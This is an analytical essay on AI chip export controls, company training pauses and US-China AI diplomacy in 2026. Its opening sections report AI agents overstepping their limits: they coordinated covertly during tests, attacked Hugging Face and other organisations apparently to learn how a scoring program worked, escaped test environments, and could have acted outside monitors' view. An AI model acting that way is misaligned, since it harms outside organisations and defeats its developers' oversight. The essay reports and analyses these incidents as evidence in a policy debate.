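The fourth claim in the argument for chip controls is that a longer American lead, or fewer frontier developers, lowers the risk of losing control of AI. American companies stayed some months ahead of Chinese ones throughout 2026, and several accidents that year gave them reasons to slow down. Their response is the best evidence so far on whether a lead makes developers more careful.

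### Agents that broke into other people's systems

The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it had meant to isolate from each other. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

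The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI then began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

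In July Anthropic disclosed similar accidents, in which Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* repeats a Euronews report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into American and Australian government websites. The Associated Press described the American cases more mildly, saying that OpenAI agents had probed the sites.

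In all these cases AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, but none of the incidents caused a lasting loss of control. AI agents have shown some of the abilities this would require, though. When OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, they escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

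The best-documented failures happened at American companies with plenty of chips, but this doesn't show that Chinese developers have fewer failures, because they publish much less about safety. If American companies disclosed eight of every ten incidents and Chinese companies disclosed one in ten, equal numbers of incidents would look like an eightfold difference. At least one Chinese model, Kimi K3, has got around the limits of a test environment too. American companies also have more compute, so they can run more agents and have more chances of an accident.

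A lead also affects who encounters a new danger first. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, an American company will usually be the first to build an agent that can carry out a given attack. Chinese developers then have about seven months to learn from any accident involving that agent, if the American company tells them about it.

### How long the companies stopped, and what they stopped

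Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. A wider pause in September covered most work in which OpenAI's most capable models used tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in that company's riskier training environments and in cyber evaluations by outsiders.

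| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |
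| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

By December OpenAI had resumed its frontier training, while Anthropic's delay was still in effect. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

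OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about a tenth of an eight-month lead. They shortened the American lead by less than that, because the lead depends on the best American model and other American companies kept working. A pause by one company mostly sets it back against its American rivals. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Drivers can safely slow under a caution flag because the rules forbid overtaking.

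OpenAI paused in response to accidents and spent the September pause largely on repairing its security. Anthropic's November delay is closer to the care that a lead is supposed to make possible. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to better protect the model's parameters and better align the model's goals with what its developers intend. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

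How long the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities is disputed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used the group's model to estimate that the delay postpones them by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect (*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The estimate is low because research continues while the large training run is delayed. Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments are continuing, but expects them to make up only part of the lost time.

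Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after its training ends. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six-week delay if the company keeps it up throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait applies to each new model, so it repeatedly interrupts AI's acceleration of its own development.

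Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The post still accepts that the company postponed something, because its October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

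The longest item in the table may be the best example of a company spending a lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. But Anthropic delayed only the release, so work on the next model could continue.

### China as a reason for and against slowing

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

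That condition fits the argument that only a developer with a lead can afford to be careful. But a competitor can be American, and chip controls don't hold back American competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of that size over China, but could be most of the lead over the nearest American company. Anthropic accepted the delay anyway, which suggests it was willing to be more careful than its February policy required.

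Amodei still rejects a complete pause. He gives three reasons, and only one of them, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, concerns rivals abroad. The others are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it or how Anthropic would notice that it was wrong. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every country. If he would not, his opposition to a pause does not depend on fear of China.

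OpenAI complained that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories had comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* discusses competition between countries, but its main proposal is a set of common capability thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that it had adequate safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that these would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. Altman had said in September that pacing AI doesn't mean stopping it, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

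Opponents of a slowdown made the strongest appeals to competition with China. Trump cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and in late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. These arguments give more weight to national advantage than to the danger that an American company could lose control of its systems, though they don't deny that danger.

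Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded differently to the calls for restraint, which by then included Amodei's essay and an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had itself delayed a model. If each company can judge when to wait, neither a law nor a lead over China is essential, but a company that waits alone can lose ground to competitors that don't.

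So the president didn't accept a slowdown even though the United States already had a lead. Supporters of chip controls can reply that a lead of several months is too short to be reassuring, and that a longer one would weaken the China objection. That is possible, but the 2026 evidence doesn't show it. Trump treated the lead as something to protect, and a longer lead could be described the same way.

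### Alexander's estimate of what safety costs

The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that this fear of losing the lead was greatly exaggerated. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* is about rules against hostile superintelligence and other catastrophic dangers, but he supports export controls largely to keep superintelligence away from dictators.

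He starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thinks is worth one to two years. He estimates the cost of the safety rules that American legislators had been discussing, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The rules would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar testing. He expects training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth at most. People at AI companies told him to allow ten times as much because of complexity, staff and delay. That brings the total to 1% of the training cost, and he adds perhaps another 1% for later demands such as outside audits and chip tracking.

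A 2% increase in costs would reduce the tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. If leads grow with the logarithm of compute, this would use up about 0.9% of the lead (log₁₀ 1.02), or three to six days of a one- to two-year lead.

Alexander also considers a case where he is wrong by a factor of ten, so that each rule adds 10% to the cost of training, and where there are ten such rules. Training would then cost 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as much, and the advantage would fall to about 3.9. The United States would lose around 40% of its lead. Even this would do less damage than the chip sales that Nvidia was seeking. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress projection that those sales would cut the American advantage in compute added during 2026 from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. He finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules because of China while supporting the sales, as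 David Sacks did.

He adds that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Better security at data centres makes it harder for an AI system to escape and for a Chinese spy to enter. Chip tracking would help inspectors check compliance with a future agreement, and in the meantime it would expose smuggling.

This is a good answer to the claim that disclosure and testing would make the United States lose the race to China. It applies much less to rules designed to slow AI down. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A company can't shorten a waiting period by spending more, so the rule's effect is measured in time rather than as a share of the training budget. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work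 by three and a half to five months. Those delays would use up far more of a six-to-eight-month lead than three to six days would.

Alexander thought that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially might come, perhaps in the 2030s, and accepted that competition with China would then be a relevant objection. The head of a leading developer proposed such rules the following year. But because Chinese developers depend on American models, slowing American companies wouldn't necessarily shrink their lead by the full length of the delay. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its companies by law without first reaching an agreement with China.

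### Rivals that chip controls don't reach

Even a very large lead over China may give a company little room to delay its work if its nearest rival is American. Suppose that one American company is two months ahead of another and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it delays its work by six weeks, it is still six and a half months ahead of the Chinese developer but only two weeks ahead of its American rival. If stricter chip controls put the Chinese developer 14 months behind, the company still could not delay by more than two months without falling behind its American rival.

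The companies' statements in 2026 fit this picture fairly well. OpenAI said it was worried about other laboratories' standards. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". When Amodei explained why six weeks was a long delay, he first compared it with the gap between American companies.

The companies can't easily solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. Regulators might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal, UA.News reports. Companies would also have trouble checking each other. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, but its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate it differently. In September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on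 Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei warned that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would endanger the public, according to InfoCom.

A law could bind all the American companies, which is why Amodei wants one alongside chip controls. In the example above, if Congress required both American companies to delay by six weeks, the leader would stay two months ahead of its American rival, while its lead over the Chinese developer would shrink from eight months to six and a half. The lead over the Chinese developer would then limit how long the delay could last, so chip controls that widened that lead to 14 months would allow a much longer delay.

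The US government has shown that it can act quickly against American companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that action by the government made two of the country's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The government didn't need a treaty with China to do this. But taking a model out of service doesn't stop its developer from training the next one.

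How much a law could achieve within the American lead depends on how long safety work takes. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown, far more than any lead over China the United States is likely to have. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Chip controls could be one way to slow China, but they are a fallback in his plan. If Amodei is right that better practices and a moderate slowdown can make the dangers very small, a lead of a year or so might be enough.

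Opposition also comes from people who want stricter rules than the companies or the White House do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill would apply to American developers no matter how far behind China was.

By early December, Amodei's proposals to protect the American lead had advanced further than his proposals to make American companies use it carefully. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei backed three bills on chips. One of them, the Chip Security Act, was on its way into the annual defence act. The rules for companies had only been outlined in an essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. That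 would allow California or New York to act first, though neither could block chip sales to China.

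## From Geneva to Shenzhen, chip controls and cooperation with China

The fifth claim in the argument for chip controls is that their side effects, including any damage to cooperation with China, don't cancel out the benefit. Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, and even Amodei, who distrusts the Chinese government, wants to try to coordinate with it. Neither plan can work if the controls lead China to refuse to cooperate. The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI repeatedly since 2023, while the US tightened its chip rules, loosened them and tightened them again.

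### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, a month after BIS extended its export controls to the H800, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main forum for global rules. The two sides published no agreement and announced no second round before Biden left office.

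The safety meeting in Geneva turned into an argument about American restrictions. Critics of the controls can cite this, but it doesn't show that the talks would have gone better without them. Chinese officials may have had little interest in safety anyway, as Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk. An official who doesn't want to discuss safety can complain about chips instead.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, the two presidents met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, Xi criticised the "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few important technologies. The agreement on nuclear weapons required little of either government, since neither had announced a plan to let AI launch them. It also didn't cover the companies that train frontier models.

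Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to China. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics. It did not retract the nuclear statement.

### China's plan for global rules

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The Chinese plan calls on governments to assess the risks of AI and to help poorer countries gain access to the technology. In his speech, Li named a shortage of chips among the obstacles to AI development.

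China was therefore presenting safety and access to technology as parts of one negotiation, while American officials treated them as separate issues. That same month, the US government promised to allow H20 sales again as part of its trade talks, and asked for nothing on AI safety. The two governments didn't reach their next AI agreement until ten months later, so easing the controls didn't by itself lead quickly to an agreement.

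But a new dispute got in the way. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China answered the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Both governments shelved these measures under a truce in October. The episode shows that Washington can trade export controls for concessions, in this case a supply of minerals.

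### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to talk about safety protocols for AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the planned dialogue on television. Neither government's written account of that meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials also used through the rest of the year.

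Chips still influenced the meeting. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) reported that Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls, and the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted in June that Washington had announced neither. Observers disagreed about the value of the promised talks. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's forum of American specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

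By September OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave both governments more reason to discuss accidents. Trade negotiators handled much of this discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng talked about AI in New York on 20 September, during economic consultations.

Four days later Xi arrived at the White House for a three-day summit. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese account, quoted in Stan's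 *'Always under human control'* (2026), was worded differently, saying that the two countries could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of the technology.

The incident channel is the most useful part of these agreements for preventing loss of control. Agents that escape from an American company could break into Chinese computers within hours, and Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning would help them block the agents and might stop them from retaliating. But the company would have to notice the escape in time, and OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

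The leaders disagreed more about rules. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. Xi may have been sincere, but he also had an interest in limiting a technology in which American companies were ahead, much as American officials have an interest in controls that keep China behind.

### Shenzhen in November

Washington tightened the controls again just before the third meeting. The rule on remote access came out on Monday 16 November and took effect on Thursday the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions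 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way".

The summit still went ahead warmly. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. CNA found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks or China's account of the meeting, and the White House hadn't yet published its own.

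The main result on AI is known from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC after the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He added that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions, so it is unclear whether the understanding covers all military decisions or only major ones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

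The Chinese account is broader and vaguer than Bessent's. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) cites a Xinhua report in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two accounts are compatible, but Xinhua reported what Xi called for, whereas Bessent described something both presidents had accepted.

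A rule that an officer must approve every missile strike would not stop an AI agent from escaping during a company's tests. It would help in a narrower case, in which a military system acts against its makers' intentions but can't fire without a person's consent. Xi's words are closer to the danger of losing control of AI, but he didn't say what Chinese companies would have to do to keep their systems under control.

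Trump's position was also unclear. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents Trump and Xi as opposed, and Trump did tell the other leaders in Shenzhen that he was against "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But according to CNA, he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

Before the trip, Bessent had said the two sides would advance the new dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents. Sharing test methods could reduce the risk of an accident in both countries. The White House had said the dialogue would meet by November, but reports on the summit from CNA, AsiaOne and NDTV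 don't mention a session. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, had warned that the chip dispute might affect the discussion. Bloomberg also called the planned talks the countries' first AI dialogue on safety, which suggests that little remained of the Geneva talks.

### Why critics think the controls spoil cooperation

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, sets out the critics' case at length in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written for The Cairo Review in mid-2025. He worries about war between the United States and China and about the dangers of advanced AI itself. Earlier that year, he and the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin had argued that nobody could win an AI arms race between the two countries.

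Triolo traces the controls partly to researchers who wanted to restrict compute so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. By his account, their concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. A Chinese official could see a condition on every buyer as a safety measure, but a ban on one country looks like an attempt to hold that country back. The military justification doesn't reassure Beijing either because, according to Triolo, the leading Chinese AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. Guo accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries". American officials made that accusation easier to believe in 2022, when Sullivan spoke of keeping as large a lead as possible.

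The controls may also damage trust between researchers. Triolo reports that the United States had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences. When experts met in Singapore in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research, Chinese academics and safety researchers attended, but no leading Chinese AI company did. Triolo doesn't show that blacklisting kept the companies away. Blacklisting is also separate from chip limits, so the United States could keep the limits and still make it easier for Chinese safety researchers to travel and publish with Americans.

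A more serious objection is that the controls give Beijing a reason to treat safety talks as a trap. Suppose Washington proposed that both countries stop training larger models for a year. The pause would hold Chinese companies about seven months behind, and when it ended, American companies would have newer chips that the Chinese couldn't buy. Washington could make this proposal because it sincerely feared losing control of AI, or only because it wanted to stay ahead. Chinese officials would have trouble telling which, and the chip controls would make the second motive more plausible.

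Triolo fears that the race could end in violence that nobody wants. Taiwan makes the advanced chips that American companies use, so if Beijing believed those companies were close to AI that could outperform people at almost everything, it might take action against Taiwan that it otherwise wouldn't consider. He thinks a false belief that the other side is ahead could be enough to cause violence, and that talks are the best way to correct such beliefs. He also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei has since argued that a close race is the most dangerous kind and that controls make it less close.

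Triolo wants the United States to build confidence by offering looser controls on some technology, such as chips for running trained models. He would also bring Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum, where leading developers discuss safety, and encourage all developers to publish their models' parameters. Publishing the parameters would help each government see what the other's companies can do. It would also make a dangerous model impossible to recall, so someone worried about loss of control might accept the rest of his plan but reject this part.

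He went too far in claiming that American policy would "continue to preclude" progress on an international safety regime. A year later the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI safety, and then to a channel for incidents, while most of the controls remained in force. But these steps fall well short of the regime he had in mind, which would need common tests and agreed limits. The controls may still rule out such a regime.

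### Whether pressure brings China to the table

Supporters of the controls argue that a large American lead makes China more willing to negotiate. The Shenzhen summit offers them some evidence. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a syndicated report published by NDTV that Trump was Xi's best option and that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". By this account, the new rule gave Xi a reason to be friendlier. Chinese officials also held off on retaliating, although their suspension of a ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States was due to expire later that month.

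However, friendliness towards Trump doesn't imply readiness to accept limits on AI. In the same syndicated report, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but said it wouldn't change America's basic decision to compete with China, adding, "We need not harbor excessive illusions". He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that the United States had to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. If Beijing talks about AI mainly to prevent further controls, it may lose interest once it concludes that more controls are coming anyway.

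Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk could think of only one encouraging precedent for Chinese cooperation on a shared danger: Xi's decision to care about climate change. He doubted that it would carry over to AI, because building solar panels and electric cars brings economic benefits and gives up no military advantage. Amodei believed that China hadn't always kept its climate commitments. Any promise Beijing made under pressure would therefore need to be verified, which requires more consent from China than signing an agreement does.

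The United States could also offer to lift some controls in return for commitments on safety. The deals of 2025 show that both governments are prepared to bargain over exports, but for Beijing to accept, it must want the chips and believe that they will keep coming. Suppose that access to better American chips is worth 10 to Beijing and that admitting inspectors to Chinese data centres costs it 6. If *q* is the probability that Washington cuts off the chips once the inspectors are in, the deal is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 6. Beijing should accept only if it puts *q* below 40%. If Chinese chips improve until the American ones are worth only 5, Beijing should refuse even a completely reliable offer. (All these values are invented.)

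Recent American policy has been unreliable. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within four months, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the second Trump administration's approach erratic. Chinese demand may also be weakening. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip China could buy under licence, because Chinese companies were trying to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, the strongest American chips would remain valuable as an incentive for some time.

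But Chatham House argues that better algorithms and smuggling are steadily making hardware controls less effective. If that is right, an offer to lift them would win more concessions from China now than in five years. Trump has shown little interest in using them this way. According to CNA, he suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. He did not mention any Chinese commitment on safety as a condition.

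A trade would also reduce the lead that makes the controls attractive. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, selling enough chips to cut the American lead by a third lowers the risk only if the deal reduces enmity by more than a third. Inspections could justify a larger sale because they would restrain both countries directly, but a vague statement about human control almost certainly wouldn't.

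### What the order of events can show

If tighter controls made agreement on AI impossible, the meetings should show it. They don't.

| Date | Step on AI | Last major change to the AI chip rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks | Tightened 1 month earlier |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks, no agreement | Tightened 7 months earlier |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Tightened 13 months earlier |
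| May 2026 | Agreement to discuss AI safety | Loosened 4 months earlier |
| September 2026 | Incident channel and dialogue | Loosened 8 months earlier |
| November 2026 | People involved in military decisions | Tightened 3 days earlier |

Three of these agreements followed a tightening of the chip rules and two followed a loosening. All five came when the two presidents met in person, which suggests that the timing of their meetings mattered more than the state of the rules. Presidents like to leave a summit with something to announce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who said both sides might prefer to begin with something relatively easy. He was comparing farm trade with AI and chips, but the same preference may explain why the AI agreements were so modest.

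Both governments were also under other pressures throughout. In 2026 both wanted to preserve a trade truce that was due to expire on 10 January 2027. American manufacturers needed Chinese rare earths, and China wanted lower tariffs. Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress when he went to Shenzhen, and a Taiwanese scholar told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win". Nobody can isolate the effect of the chip controls, because there were so few meetings and so much changed from one to the next.

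The talks also influence the controls. Trump put off tougher limits on chips before he went to Shenzhen, CNA notes, and told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." So friendly talks may coincide with loose controls because the talks kept the controls loose, even if loose controls do nothing to make talks friendlier. Anyone who relies on a long American lead for safety should count this as a drawback of summits.

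China's retaliation provides slightly better evidence. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest against arms sales to Taiwan, so it is willing to punish Washington by stopping talks on a shared danger. But it has answered export controls mainly with restrictions on minerals, and in their statements of 17 November 2026 the ministries threatened countermeasures without mentioning the AI dialogue. This suggests that Beijing has kept export controls and the AI dialogue partly separate, at least in public.

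Beijing may not go on doing so. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill to further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably be a "pretty big red line" for China. American agencies have also warned companies that they could have their assets confiscated under new Chinese regulations if they comply with American export controls, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

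The disorder around the controls may have hurt the talks more than the controls themselves. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably narrowed since the scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China. She explained that Chinese officials could see the infighting in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to". Stable rules, even strict ones, would remove that difficulty.

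The agreements so far require too little of either government to show whether the critics' main fear is justified. Even bitter enemies can agree that a machine shouldn't start a nuclear war. The controls might not affect statements of that kind but still make China refuse inspections or a limit on training runs. None of the announcements from these meetings mentions either government asking the other for such measures.

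The Super Intelligence Dialogue could be a somewhat harder test of the claim that tight controls prevent practical cooperation. The claim will look weaker if officials meet and exchange methods for testing advanced models while the November rule is in force, and stronger if Beijing cancels and cites the rule as the reason. Trump and Xi have scheduled their fourth meeting of the year for 14 and 15 December in Miami.
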